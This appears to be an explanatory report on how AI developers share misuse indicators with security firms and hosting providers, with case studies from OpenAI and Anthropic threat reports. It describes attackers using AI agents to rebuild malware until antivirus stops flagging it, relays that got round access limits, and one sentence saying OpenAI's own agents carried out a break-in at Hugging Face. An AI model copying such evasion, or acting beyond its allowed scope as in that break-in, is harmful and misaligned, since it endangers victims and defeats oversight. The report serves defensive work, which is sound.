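# How AI developers share indicators of misuse with security firms and hosting providers

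## What a misuse indicator is and how it can lead to a takedown

Companies that build AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, look for customers who use those models to commit fraud, break into computers or spread propaganda, and close their accounts. But the attacker's website stays up, the malicious program keeps running on victims' machines, and the attacker can easily switch to another company's model. Developers therefore pass some of what they find to organisations that can act where they cannot, including other developers, security firms, governments and the companies that sell domain names or rent out servers. They also publish threat reports, which describe misuse they found and stopped. The vocabulary and most of the tools come from computer security, where practitioners shared traces of attacks long before people could misuse chatbots. A newer question is whether developers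 could use the same channels to share warnings about AI agents, which are models that use tools to pursue a goal over many steps without a person approving each one.

A misuse indicator is a trace of harmful use that someone else can search for, such as an account, an internet address or a recurring way of phrasing requests. Many are also indicators of compromise, the security industry's term for the technical traces of an intrusion. These are usually internet addresses, domain names or file hashes, which are short fingerprints that a program computes from a file's contents. A behavioural pattern is the way an attacker works, rather than the addresses and files they use. Security firms call such patterns "tactics, techniques and procedures". The distinction is loose, and *Indicators of Compromise* (Paine et al., 2023), a reference document from the Internet Engineering Task Force, counts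 an attacker's methods as indicators too.

### An invented case

Suppose a developer runs a classifier, a program that scores conversations for signs of misuse. It flags an account whose owner asked the model to alter a password-stealing program until antivirus software stops recognising it. An investigator opens the session and finds the program, which the customer uploaded, so the investigator can compute its hash. The code contains the address of the server that collects the stolen passwords. Later in the session, the customer asks for a text message in Dutch about a waiting parcel and provides a link to include, which leads to a domain imitating a delivery company. The account is also linked to an email address and a payment card.

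The developer bans the account and sends the traces to four organisations.

A peer developer, another company that builds and serves AI models, receives the email address, a scrambled form of the card number and a description of the requests. The email address matches none of its accounts, but the card matches one opened the day after the ban. A reviewer finds the same Dutch messages there and closes the account. If the customer had switched cards, the peer would have had only the description of the requests to search with.

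The security firm receives the hash, the domain and the server address. It searches the records that its software sends back from clients' computers and finds the file on eleven machines. It adds all three indicators to its threat feed, a regularly updated, machine-readable list that subscribers load into their defences. Its analysts also notice that the program contacts its server every ninety seconds with an oddly formed request. This pattern leads them to a second server, which the developer never saw.

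The registrar, which sold the domain name, finds that the domain was registered six days ago and that the page uses a copied logo. It suspends the domain, and the link stops working everywhere. If the attacker had planted the page on a bakery's existing website, suspending the domain would have cut off the bakery's site and email too. The *CPH Guide to Abuse Reporting Practices* (2021), from the Contracted Party House, which represents domain registrars and registries, warns of this collateral damage and tells complainants to contact the host first.

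The hosting provider, a company that rents out servers, cloud computing or web space, traces the server address to a reseller, which rents the machine to its own customers. The host forwards the complaint to the reseller, and two days later the server goes offline. Nobody tells the developer whether the reseller suspended its customer or the customer moved elsewhere.

In a takedown, a company suspends a server, website, domain or account that it provides. The registrar did this, and the reseller may have done so too.

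### What an abuse desk needs before it suspends a customer

A host's abuse desk receives such complaints. Best practices from M3AAWG (2015), an industry working group against online abuse, set out a fixed sequence for handling them. The desk confirms that the complaint is valid, notifies the customer with instructions for a fix, cites the terms the customer has broken, allows time and checks the result. The host suspends the account if the customer does not respond and terminates it if the abuse continues. Customers get this chance to fix the problem because most hijacked accounts belong to people who failed to update their software. If an account was opened fraudulently, however, the host should take care not to alert the owner and should not let the owner retrieve any data. The desk therefore has to work out early whether the customer is a victim or a culprit, and an internet address alone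 does not help it decide.

A registrar that cannot verify the abuse will probably do nothing, so a usable complaint contains much more than the indicator. Under the registrars' guide, a complaint should include the exact web address, the date and time, a description of the harm, screenshots, steps for reproducing the abuse, the reporter's contact details and any reply from the host.

A host's response depends at least as much on who sends the report. *Tickets to Hide* (Bijmans, van Eeten and van Wegberg, 2026) studies internal records that Dutch investigators seized in a September 2020 raid on a host with a bad reputation. Over nine years the host received 1,309,540 abuse reports. Only 2.6% of them led to a notice to the customer, or 9.7% excluding copyright complaints, which made up most of the total. But when Spamhaus, which publishes blocklists, reported servers controlling networks of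 hijacked computers, 84% of its reports led to a notice, and the customer had six hours to fix the problem. Spamhaus could blocklist the host's entire network if the host ignored its reports, and after one such listing the host complained to a customer that thousands of people could no longer send email. Netcraft, a takedown service, vets its phishing reports and checks afterwards that the page has gone, and 72% of its reports led to a notice. Automated complaints from software that guards logins rarely led to one.

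These figures count notices, which are weaker than takedowns, and they come from a single company that did as little as it could. A conscientious host would presumably do better on every measure. But an AI developer has no blocklist with which to threaten hosts. It can try to become one of the trusted reporters for whom M3AAWG suggests priority handling, or it can pass the address to an organisation that hosts already heed.

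### Why some indicators last longer than others

In February 2013 the security firm Mandiant published a report on a Chinese hacking group, with appendices full of indicators. David Bianco, a security analyst, noticed that defenders focused on the list of domains and paid little attention to the appendix on how the group's tools behaved. His blog post *The Pyramid of Pain* (2013) ranks indicators by how much trouble it causes an attacker when defenders can detect and block them.

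Indicators differ in how hard they are for an attacker to replace. File hashes are the easiest, because changing a single bit of a file produces an entirely different hash. Internet addresses come next, and a competent attacker can change them quickly. A domain takes slightly more effort, since someone must register it, pay for it and host it, and a new one could take a day or two to become visible across the internet. The distinctive marks that a tool leaves on a network or machine, such as a misspelt identifier in its web requests, are harder to change because the attacker must reconfigure the tool. An attacker who loses a whole tool must find or write another and learn to use it. Behaviour is the hardest to replace, because an attacker whose methods no longer work must learn new ones or give up.

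Paine and colleagues add that behavioural patterns, though durable, also catch legitimate users who happen to work in a similar way to attackers, while a hash identifies one file with practically no false alarms. They see this as a reason to collect indicators from every level, including the fragile ones, which are easy to deploy and which attackers do not always change. In their experience of protecting public bodies, regularly refreshed lists of addresses disrupted attackers who used Cobalt Strike, a commercial intrusion tool. This is practitioners' testimony, and they say that the exact trade-offs still need research.

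The table lists indicators roughly from easiest to hardest to replace. Neither work rates payment details, API keys (secret strings a program uses to identify itself to a developer's service) or prompt patterns (recurring wording or sequences of requests), so those entries are inferred by the same reasoning, without measurements.

| Indicator | Who can act on it | How easily the attacker replaces it | Risk of hitting an innocent party |
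|---|---|---|---|
| File hash | Security firms; anyone who scans files | Trivially; any edit gives a new hash | Almost none, unless the file is an ordinary administration tool |
| Internet address | Hosting provider; anyone with a firewall | Very easily | High if customers share the address or the host has reassigned it |
| Email or payment detail | Any developer or host where the attacker signs up | Email at once; a card with some effort | Low for a throwaway mailbox, higher for a stolen card |
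| API key | The developer that issued it | Needs a new account or another stolen key | High if stolen: the rightful owner loses service, though the theft stops too |
| Domain | Registrar; host; operators of domain filters | Easily, with some cost and delay | Low if the attacker registered it, high if the attacker hijacked it |
| Prompt pattern | Developers | Rewording defeats a match on text; a match on purpose lasts longer | Moderate; security researchers and students ask similar things |
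| Behavioural pattern | Security firms and defenders; developers; hosts, as far as they can see traffic | Slowly; the attacker must change working habits | Considerable; administrators do many of the same things |

Bianco judged the upper levels by the hours of research, programming and training an attacker would need to replace what defenders had detected. A model that writes code reduces those hours, at least for tools. The customer in the invented case was using one to get a new hash, and could equally have asked it to rewrite the program. It is unclear how much this narrows the gap between the levels, but behaviour should remain a more durable indicator than files, because the attacker still has to get into a system and act there.

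### Formats, platforms and limits on onward sharing

People often share indicators by email or spreadsheet. For larger volumes, they can use a common language called STIX. *Introduction to Structured Threat Information Expression (STIX)*, from OASIS, the standards body that maintains the language, describes three kinds of building block: those for observable facts such as files and addresses, those for concepts such as a campaign, an attacker or an indicator, and those that link the others together. In STIX, the invented case is a small graph in which a campaign uses a piece of malware, the malware communicates with a server, and a hash indicates the malware. A companion protocol, TAXII, moves these graphs between machines. OASIS approved the current versions of both in June 2021 (OASIS, 2021), building on specifications from the US Department of Homeland Security.

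The links matter because an indicator is hard to use on its own. A defender who knows what role an address played and when it was last seen in use can decide whether to block it or only log it.

MISP is open-source software that organisations use to store and exchange indicators. Each participant can run its own copy and synchronise it with those of partners it trusts. According to MISP's *Open source threat intelligence* page, a participant can choose who receives each item, down to a single attribute. The software also checks entries for matches, so two companies with different pieces of evidence about one campaign may discover the connection. It can read and write data in the STIX format.

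The Traffic Light Protocol sets how far recipients may share information. Its standard text is *Traffic Light Protocol (TLP)*, published by FIRST, an international association of incident response teams. TLP:RED information is for the individual recipients only. TLP:AMBER lets them share it with people who need it within their organisation and among its clients, while TLP:AMBER+STRICT keeps it inside the organisation. TLP:GREEN permits sharing within a wider community but not through public channels, and TLP:CLEAR puts no limit on sharing. Some people mix up the two amber labels, including Paine and colleagues, who swap their definitions.

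These labels affect takedowns. If the developer marks the server address as amber, the security firm may load it into its clients' firewalls, but it needs the developer's explicit permission to report the address to the host, which is not its client. This restriction helps keep the attacker from learning of the investigation, but it also leaves the server online in the meantime.

### How little threat feeds overlap

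How much a developer's indicators would add to the feeds that defenders already buy depends on how complete those feeds are. The best-known measurement, *A different cup of TI?* (Bouwman, Griffioen and colleagues, 2020), is now several years old. Vendors' licences normally keep researchers out of this market, but one of the team gained access through an internship at an organisation that subscribed to two leading vendors. Such high-end feeds cost roughly $100,000 to $650,000 a year. The data covered 2013 to 2018 and included 420,173 indicators. Each vendor uses its own names for hacking groups, so the researchers matched the names using a public list and found 22 groups that both vendors claimed to track.

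For those 22 groups, on average 2.8% of internet addresses, 4.0% of domains and 2.5% of file hashes appeared in both vendors' data. The highest overlap for any one group was 21%, for addresses. Less than 1% of the paid indicators appeared in any of four free feeds. When both vendors listed the same indicator, one listed it more than a month after the other on average, though that figure is based on only 44 cases.

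Nobody has a complete list of malicious servers to check a feed against, so the researchers used overlap between vendors' feeds to estimate coverage. This measure is reasonable but imperfect, since some of the mismatch could come from vendors defining a "group" differently. However, they chose methods that favoured finding overlap, such as treating an indicator as valid for 360 days where earlier work had used 30, and still found hardly any. This strongly suggests that each vendor saw only a small part of what these groups did. The customers the researchers interviewed seemed untroubled and valued short, well-chosen lists because those took less of their analysts' time.

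If feeds miss this much, even a short list can help when it comes from an observer who sees different activity. Bouwman, Le Pochat and colleagues found some support for this in *Helping hands*, a study of a volunteer sharing community. Existing detection systems already covered 58.4% of the domains on the community's overall blocklist, but only 25.1% of those related to COVID-19.

### What only the developer sees

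An AI developer can read the attacker's requests, while a host can see traffic and billing records, a registrar sees a registration, and a security firm sees files and connections once they reach a client's machine. In the invented case, the investigator knew that the text messages would be in Dutch before anyone had received one, and knew what the program was for without taking it apart. Requests can also reveal intended victims, failed attempts and the next step in a plan, which the other companies would not learn from their own records.

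An AI developer has an incomplete view of misuse. Customers lie about their purposes, and a request for help with an intrusion may come from a tester the target has hired. The developer usually cannot tell whether an attack went ahead or succeeded. If an attacker splits the work among different developers' models, each developer sees only part of it.

Passing this knowledge on is even harder, because the session is a customer's private conversation and the law limits what the developer may share. Paine and colleagues observe that people who share indicators often remove context to protect privacy, especially in large groups with little mutual trust, and that this makes the indicators much less useful. There is also no agreed vocabulary for the AI-specific part. *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Krawczyk, Szczepkowski and colleagues, 2026) calls for new types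 of indicator, but for attacks on AI systems rather than crimes committed with them.

A hosting provider's abuse desk wants evidence it can check. The developer's information is most useful before the campaign starts, but a host that inspects the server at that point may see no sign of misuse, because the machine is idle and the customer has paid the bill.

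## OpenAI's threat reports, 2024 to 2026

On 14 February 2024, OpenAI and Microsoft, its main investor, announced that OpenAI had closed accounts belonging to five hacking groups, which the companies linked to the governments of China, Iran, North Korea and Russia. Microsoft's security analysts were already tracking these groups and shared information that helped OpenAI find the accounts. The hackers had mostly wanted help with ordinary tasks, such as background research, translation and debugging.

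OpenAI modeled the form of its later reports on those of social media companies, which had for years published accounts of the influence operations they removed. An influence operation is an attempt to sway public opinion by people who hide who they are. In its May 2024 report, *Disrupting deceptive uses of AI by covert influence operations*, OpenAI credited those reports with helping to make its own investigations possible and said it was publishing to promote information sharing, "as other tech companies do". Ben Nimmo, one of OpenAI's principal investigators, had previously led threat intelligence at Meta, according to his biography in OpenAI's *Event Replay* (2025).

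Some of the operations were also already known. The May 2024 report covered Spamouflage, a Chinese network that attacks critics of Beijing. A year earlier, Meta had called it the largest covert influence operation it had ever disrupted and linked it to Chinese law enforcement (Michigan Public, 2024). Meta had also published a spreadsheet of the network's indicators, which OpenAI's investigators were still citing in 2026.

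OpenAI published an update in October 2024, followed by collections of cases in February, June and October 2025 and in February 2026. The June 2025 collection covered ten cases, including a scam from Cambodia, comment spam from the Philippines and deceptive job schemes. WPTV's *‘Evolution, not revolution’* reported that by October 2025 the company counted more than 40 networks disrupted since early 2024. Since June 2026 OpenAI has favoured shorter reports on one or two operations each. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, from October 2026, describes a Russian operation behind a fake research centre in Latin America and an Iranian one that planted articles under invented bylines.

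### A malware project and a reused email address

The clearest takedown by an outside company came in the case of a malware campaign that OpenAI called ScopeCreep, described in its June 2025 report, *Disrupting malicious uses of AI*. According to Cybersecurity Help's *OpenAI bans accounts linked to Russian and Chinese threat actors exploiting ChatGPT*, the Russian-speaking operators used ChatGPT to write Windows malware, debug code in several languages and set up servers to control infected machines. They registered with temporary email addresses and used each account for one session, to make a small improvement to the code.

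That habit made the accounts and email addresses nearly useless as indicators. The code was a better lead because the operators had to keep it between sessions and eventually put it where victims could download it. According to the report, as quoted by the security news site CISO2CISO, OpenAI's "industry partners" took down the malicious code repository. OpenAI did not name the partners, though they presumably included the company that hosted the repository. OpenAI said that quick reporting "may have" limited the damage.

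This is close to the path in the invented case, from a chat session to a takedown by someone else. It also suited the host unusually well because the files were already public, so the host could inspect them without relying on OpenAI's account of what the customer had said to a chatbot.

An email address proved more useful in a case from October 2025. OpenAI banned accounts that were preparing phishing messages and scripts, and whose activity overlapped with that of hacking groups tracked by the security firms Proofpoint and Volexity. OpenAI's *Cyber Operation* (2025) notes that, in at least one instance, the address used to register a ChatGPT account had reportedly also been used to send phishing messages. The address tied an OpenAI customer to attacks that other companies had seen.

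### Scams that needed websites

OpenAI's February 2026 report, *Disrupting malicious uses of our models*, begins with two scams that very likely operated from Cambodia. In the first, which OpenAI named Date Bait, the scammers bought social media ads for a fake dating service called Klub Romantis and targeted Indonesian men with keywords such as "golf" and "yachts". A link in the ad opened a chatbot presented as a flirtatious receptionist, which sent the target to the messaging app Telegram. There the scammers used both automated replies and workers who wrote and translated messages with ChatGPT. They steered the target to dating platforms called LoveCode and SexAction and pressed him to pay for a series of "tasks", each more expensive than the last.

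Much of OpenAI's evidence came from the scammers' use of ChatGPT for office work. They had it produce daily reports that gave each target a "kill" value, the sum they expected to extract at the end. One user who asked for tax advice gave their occupation as "scammer". Judging by the daily reports, the scammers worked on hundreds of targets at a time and took in thousands of dollars a day, but OpenAI could not verify either figure.

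The second scam, False Witness, targeted people who had already lost money to fraud. Its operators invented at least six law firms that promised to recover the losses for a 15% fee, paid in advance. One linked website imitated the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center, and its "file a complaint" button led to a Telegram account run by impostors.

Registrars and hosts could have suspended these websites. OpenAI does not say who hosted them, whether it reported them or whether they were taken offline. It ends its accounts of both cases with nearly identical statements that it is dedicated to collaborating with "industry peers and authorities". The FBI and one of the impersonated law firms issued public warnings about False Witness, but OpenAI does not claim to have prompted those warnings.

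OpenAI made a firmer statement about sharing indicators in a similar case five months later. *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) describes a network in or around Poipet, a Cambodian border city, that ran investment, romance and gambling scams and posed as police to demand fines. OpenAI began investigating after a lead from WhatsApp, banned the accounts and then "shared relevant indicators with industry partners and relevant authorities". The report neither prints the indicators nor names the recipients. Police may have had an interest beyond the fraud, since the users also kept records of workers' debts and fines and translated conversations about apparent detention and escape attempts.

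### An operation spread over many platforms

The longest case in the February 2026 collection concerns one ChatGPT account, which OpenAI linked to a person associated with Chinese law enforcement. In mid-October 2025 the user asked for help with a plan to discredit Sanae Takaichi, a Japanese politician who had criticised the state of human rights in Inner Mongolia and later became prime minister. The plan included negative comments, complaints to politicians from fake email accounts posing as foreign residents, and posts stirring up anger about American tariffs. The model refused, but at the end of the month the user asked it to polish a status report on the campaign, which had apparently gone ahead without ChatGPT.

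The status report mentioned a hashtag meaning "right-wing symbiont". OpenAI's investigators searched for it and found a small number of posts on X, the art site Pixiv and the blogging service Blogspot, starting in late October, with memes attacking Takaichi. A YouTube channel created on 27 October used the hashtag and later switched to a more idiomatic Japanese version. A rare phrase from a private conversation had become an indicator that any platform could search for. Most of the posts on X and Pixiv drew no reaction, and the most popular meme found on Pixiv had 108 views. The user reported that the platforms removed almost 200 of the operation's accounts within days.

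The investigators matched other claims in the same way. The user described a website that published personal details of more than 20 dissidents under the name "pro-Japan exhibition hall". Those words form the logo of a site called Revealscum, which OpenAI had tied to Spamouflage in May 2024. OpenAI prints the site's domain with brackets around the dot, a security convention that prevents accidental clicks on dangerous links. The user also described creating fake accounts of leading dissidents on the social network Bluesky. A manual search found five accounts in the name of one of these dissidents, Hui Bo, all created on 5 December 2024.

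Each company could see only part of this. OpenAI had the plan and the progress reports but hardly any of the propaganda, because other tools or people had produced it. The social networks could see the posts and fake accounts but didn't have the documents that explained them. The user also claimed that teams in the province had tried DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5, Chinese open-weight models that anyone can download and run without involving the developer. OpenAI could not confirm this. If it is true, no developer could have monitored that part of the work. The reports described 300 operators in one province and activity on more than 300 foreign platforms, so even a company that monitored its own service very well would have missed most of it.

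OpenAI learned of the operation when someone asked for help with paperwork, and it discovered the Russian operation it exposed in October 2026 in much the same way. NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026) reports that the Russian operators mostly used ChatGPT to write reports for unnamed superiors. In most cases, OpenAI did not see them use its models to make campaign content, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026). Reports to superiors can reveal a whole organisation, but operators have reason to exaggerate in them, so OpenAI looked for the posts themselves.

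Other actors divided their work among commercial models. OpenAI's investigation of Operation No Bell, also in the February 2026 collection, started with a lead from Meta about a network praising Russia in African media. OpenAI found a ChatGPT account writing posts for Facebook Pages that posed as local news outlets. The same user wrote articles for real news sites, many of them under the name Dr Manuel Godsin, who supposedly held a PhD from the University of Bergen. OpenAI found no record of him in the university's library, and the photograph used for him also appeared on a St Petersburg law student's profile. The user asked ChatGPT for image prompts to use in Gemini, Google's model, and had ChatGPT modify a picture that Gemini had apparently made. That picture became the banner of a Facebook Page about Kenya. Meta banned the Pages, but OpenAI does not say whether it told Google about the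 use of Gemini.

The Russian operation described in OpenAI's *Operation “Stop News”* (2025) used other companies' AI tools to make its videos. OpenAI had exposed the operation in October 2024, but neither a ban nor publicity kept it away for long. Competing developers can sometimes learn from each other's publications, and OpenAI's October collection, *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025), links to one of Anthropic's threat reports. But published reports reach competitors late. The hashtag campaign against Takaichi began in late October 2025, and OpenAI released its account on 25 February 2026, according to the collection's introductory page, *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026). OpenAI does not say whether it warned X, Pixiv or the Japanese government in the meantime.

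### What OpenAI prints and whom it tells

Two further OpenAI reports help show what the company usually discloses. *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (June 2026) covers two groups of Chinese accounts, one that blamed data centres for rising electricity bills and another that attacked American tariffs and technology policy. *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (August 2026) covers accounts in Russia that promoted the International Burke Institute, a self-described "expert community" based in Israel. The table compares the main cases published between February and August 2026.

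| Case | Source of the lead | What a reader could search for | Who received information | Action by other companies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Date Bait, February | Not stated | Names of fake dating services | General pledge to work with peers and authorities | None reported |
| False Witness, February | Not stated | Screenshots of scam sites and posts | The same general pledge | None reported |
| No Bell, February | Meta | Facebook Page names and a false byline | Not stated | Meta banned the Pages |
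| Chinese law enforcement account, February | Not stated | One domain, two hashtags, descriptions of fake accounts | Not stated | Platforms removed almost 200 accounts, by the user's count |
| Data centre and tariff campaigns, June | Not stated | Hashtags and screenshots of posts | Not stated | X suspended some accounts independently |
| Poipet scams, July | WhatsApp | No names, domains or accounts | Unnamed industry partners and authorities | None reported |
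| Burke Institute, August | OpenAI's inquiry into AI-generated posts | The institute's name and Telegram channels | Not stated | None reported |

Most of what OpenAI publishes is useful to a journalist or a social media investigator. A security firm would find little to load into a threat feed, because these four reports contain no file hashes, server addresses or attackers' email addresses. They also lack a machine-readable list like the one Meta published for Spamouflage. This is partly because a propaganda campaign may involve no malicious files. But the scams depended on websites, payments and messaging accounts that other companies could have blocked.

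OpenAI does not name any hosting provider or registrar as a recipient in the four reports. Campus Technology's *OpenAI Report Identifies Malicious Use of AI in Cloud-Based Cyber Threats* (2025) mentions coordination with cloud providers but does not name them. The February report includes a website for a consulting firm that OpenAI suspected was a front for recruiting American officials. The site had gone offline by the time of publication. OpenAI does not say who removed it, and the owners may have taken it down themselves.

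The company is more forthcoming about the help it receives. It credits Meta in one case and WhatsApp, which Meta owns, in another. OpenAI's *Romance-baiting scam* (2025) mentions that Meta had found related activity from a scam compound in Cambodia. OpenAI usually refers to the recipients of its own information as "partners" or "authorities". These recipients may prefer to stay anonymous, or may have received the material on terms that forbid publicity, so the missing names do not show that OpenAI shares little. But without the names, readers cannot tell from the reports whether a hosting provider ever received a warning it could have used.

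### Who chooses the cases, and who can check them

OpenAI decides which cases to publish, and its count of 40 networks has no denominator, so readers cannot tell whether the company caught most of the serious misuse on its service or a small part of it. OpenAI also says little about how long networks use its service before it shuts them down, which is one of the most important missing facts for anyone judging the reports as a warning system. A reader raised this question about the Poipet case in a comment on *LLM-Based Social Engineering Scams* (2026), a post by the security expert Bruce Schneier on his blog, Schneier on Security. OpenAI's report says only that the disruption happened "earlier this year".

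The choice of cases can also serve the company's interests. The June 2026 report concerned criticism of data centres, on which OpenAI depends, and false claims that ChatGPT users' data had been compromised. OpenAI placed the activity in the lowest of six categories for how far influence operations spread, and found no evidence that it had moved public opinion. It argued that the campaigns mattered because of what they revealed about Chinese operators' intentions, and acknowledged that they exploited concerns Americans already had. That is a fair reason to publish, but OpenAI might not have reported such small campaigns if they had targeted another industry. The series also covers customers' misuse of the models, and OpenAI has dealt separately with the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, which its own agents carried out.

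Anyone with a search engine can check some of the evidence. OpenAI examined 36 articles linked to experts on the Burke Institute's website and found that 34 were copies of work published elsewhere. The site also listed at least three current or former experts from the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank. None of them had heard of the institute, according to Brandt in *The influence operation that ran on borrowed reputations*. The institute rejected the allegations when the French newspaper Le Monde reported them (The Jerusalem Post, 2026). The copied articles show that the site was deceptive, but outsiders cannot check OpenAI's claim that the people promoting it were in Russia, because only OpenAI holds the account records. OpenAI said that it could not determine how those users were connected to the institute or to the people in Israel who seemed to represent it.

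In the Chinese case, readers can also find the hashtag and the fake Bluesky accounts, but they cannot see the prompts or learn how OpenAI connected the user to law enforcement. Goldstein, a researcher at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, responded to one of OpenAI's takedown reports by calling for more transparency and data sharing across the internet. Giving vetted researchers access to the underlying records would answer part of the criticism without making everything public.

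OpenAI gives no general explanation in its 2026 reports for what it leaves out. Some reasons are apparent from the redactions. Its investigators removed details from the scammers' documents and blurred comments by social media users who had nothing to do with an operation. Other reasons can be inferred, since the prompts are private conversations and a full account of how the company recognised an actor would help that actor return unnoticed. These reasons justify keeping prompts and detection methods out of a public report, but they are much weaker grounds for withholding a fake law firm's domain, which the scammers were already advertising to their victims.

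## Anthropic's September 2026 report and its published indicators

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, publishes some of the details that OpenAI leaves out. In April 2026 it found a Chinese studio running more than 20 dating apps on which Claude played about three in four members. The studio advertised all the members as human. Anthropic lists the studio's domains, one server address, the name of a backend hosted on Google Cloud, the identifiers of two apps and ten brand names. A registrar, a host or an app store could look these up in its own records.

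Anthropic published *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) on 10 September, according to Reuters' *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026). The report covers operations that Anthropic disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, in seven areas of harm: cyber operations, influence operations, surveillance, scams and fraud, biological misuse, conventional weapons, and the illicit copying of Claude by rival developers. Anthropic chose the most notable and novel cases and says they are not typical misuse. Nearly all involved its Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. The more capable Fable and Mythos models appear in only one case, which involved illicit copying.

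Anthropic gives each actor a number with the prefix GTG, for "generative threat group". Where it can, it adds a name outsiders will recognise. For example, it links GTG-20006 to Midnight Blizzard, Microsoft's name for a group that the American and British governments attribute to Russia's foreign intelligence service. It also names companies, such as a French advertising agency that it holds responsible for about 70 fake news sites. In the biological cases, it withholds the names of institutions, countries and pathogens because the people involved are working scientists and Anthropic does not assert that they meant harm.

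Three earlier reports preceded this one. The first, in March 2025, described a commercial network that ran influence campaigns for clients. In August, Anthropic (2025) described GTG-2002, a criminal operation that used coding agents to carry out attacks inside victims' networks, and said it would keep publishing such reports to help others strengthen their defences. In November, Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* described GTG-1002, a Chinese state-sponsored group that targeted roughly 30 organisations and broke into a handful. Some practitioners found the November report short on evidence they could use. A reader commenting under Schneier's *AI as Cyberattacker* (2025) mentioned one critic who wanted traces that defenders could look for on their own networks. The commenter replied that the group had relied mostly on open-source security-testing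 tools, whose hashes would also have flagged honest testers.

### Who received the indicators

Anthropic's general statement about sharing, that it passed intelligence to authorities and industry partners "where appropriate", is as vague as OpenAI's. Its accounts of individual cases are more specific. Anthropic told Apple and Google which identities the dating studio used to publish its apps and how the apps hid features from store reviewers. It also alerted the developers whose models the studio used for other jobs, such as making profile pictures. It informed government authorities about a case involving American naval forces, and it sent indicators from several influence operations to research groups as well as companies.

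Anthropic also received information from other organizations. OpenAI told Anthropic about people who had returned to its platform after a ban, and the tip led Anthropic to an account producing batches of 50 political tweets for a Kenyan audience. A research project called All Eyes on Wagner gave Anthropic the lead on a Russian operation at a radio station in the Central African Republic.

The fake news sites looked independent, but all of them ran behind a single deployment. Anthropic published the identifier that ties them to one customer account. This is especially useful to the hosting provider, which could use it to find the whole network without judging any article. Anthropic published only a sample of the domains and offers the full list separately. Anthropic does not say whether the host acted.

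The report gives the result of a takedown in only one case. In May 2026 Anthropic investigated a platform that gave virologists access to Claude from countries where the company does not offer it, by relaying their traffic through servers in the United States. Anthropic banned the accounts, worked with partners to take down the relays, and informed other AI developers and governments. It does not name the partners, so it is unclear whether they were hosting providers. The operator was back within days, and within weeks it was developing the platform through ordinary consumer subscriptions under new identities.

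### Malware that agents rebuild after each detection

GTG-20006 spied on Ukrainian and European government bodies, diplomats and companies in the military drone industry. Anthropic identified more than 20 targeted organisations. The group's programs included two families of Windows malware, a tool that stole passwords from browsers, and software for attacking phones.

The group used AI agents to keep security products from detecting this malware. Agents monitored whether any product had started to recognise one of the programs. If so, they repeatedly modified and rebuilt it until no product flagged it. The group then placed the new version on disposable hosting servers, from which victims' machines downloaded it. Other automated workflows chose and registered domains and set up the servers that sent phishing emails. The human operator mainly stepped in to refine the agents' instructions.

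Microsoft (2026) had described part of the same activity on 31 July, six weeks before Anthropic's report, under the name CaptiveCrunch. It thanked Anthropic and OpenAI for their help, so the companies had shared some information privately before either publication. Microsoft's account shows that the group could easily change its malware and relay servers. The group's control panel had a step-by-step builder that let an operator choose the malware's file name, server and features, and scramble the names inside the code. The panel could also send a new list of relay servers to every infected machine that was online. A host that shut down one relay would therefore have done little to disrupt the group, unless other hosts shut down the rest at about the same time.

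The table lists the main kinds of indicator in Anthropic's report and how well each works against an attacker who operates this way. The last column is inferred from the two companies' descriptions.

| Kind of indicator | Where Anthropic prints it | Effect of automated rebuilding |
|---|---|---|
| Malware names and traces on infected machines | GTG-20006 and an Iranian malware developer | Agents can change whatever a security product flags |
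| Internet addresses | GTG-50014, other hacking cases, the dating apps | None directly, but disposable servers soon make them obsolete |
| Domains | The dating apps, the fake news sites, a hacktivist | None directly, but agents can register replacements |
| Hosting identifiers | The fake news sites, the dating apps | None; the attacker must move to a new account |
| Messaging accounts | Telegram groups used by GTG-50014 | None; the attacker must move the group and its members |
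| Working methods | Most cases, in prose | Small; agents can vary single steps more easily than the overall plan |

File hashes are affected most, because every rebuild of the malware produces a new one. An old hash will not stop the next infection, but a security firm can search past records for it to find machines that the group infected with an earlier version.

Names and other fixed text stay in use until somebody notices them. Microsoft found malware that installed itself as "Cloud Sync Service" and a control panel disguised as a product called CloudSync Console from a company called Acuity Systems. The disguise was meant to reassure anyone who came across the panel, including a hosting provider's abuse desk, which would have seen a plausible business login page. But the group used the same disguise across its tools, which gave investigators a phrase to search for. Anthropic lists a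 program called CloudSyncSvc, while Microsoft calls the malware it found CornFlake. The two are probably the same program or closely related, but neither company says so, and a defender would have to work it out from the service name.

The group has kept its method of getting into email accounts much longer than its malware files. Because some devices, such as televisions, are awkward to type on, Microsoft lets people sign in by entering a short code on another device. The attackers start such a sign-in themselves and persuade the victim to enter the code on Microsoft's genuine page, which logs the attackers in. They then register a device of their own with the victim's organisation. Microsoft has seen Midnight Blizzard use this method since August 2024. Administrators can check their sign-in records for a code sign-in followed by a device registration, whatever malware the group is using.

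The sign-in sequence is a durable indicator because the attackers need its result, but smaller behavioural clues are easier to remove. Microsoft found comments in a password-stealing script that referred to Microsoft's own detection signatures and explained how to evade them. The script avoided certain commands because Microsoft's software treats them as suspicious. Bianco's ranking puts behaviour at the top, but an agent can swap one command for another almost as easily as it can rename a file.

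The rebuilding loop also depends on feedback. Agents can respond when an antivirus product blocks a file because they can test the file against that product. They get no feedback when a company quietly logs a suspicious sign-in and an analyst reads the log the next day. Publishing an indicator also gives the attacker feedback, which is a good reason to share new addresses and file traces privately first and publish them once defenders have used them.

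Anthropic concludes that attackers can now, "at least in theory", get around detections faster than defenders can produce them. It does not report how often GTG-20006 rebuilt its programs, how long a rebuild took or how long each version went unnoticed. Microsoft separately observed the group changing one of its programs rapidly. Together, the two accounts make it very likely that hashes went out of date quickly in this campaign, but neither gives a figure for how quickly.

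### Ten rented servers and a stolen key

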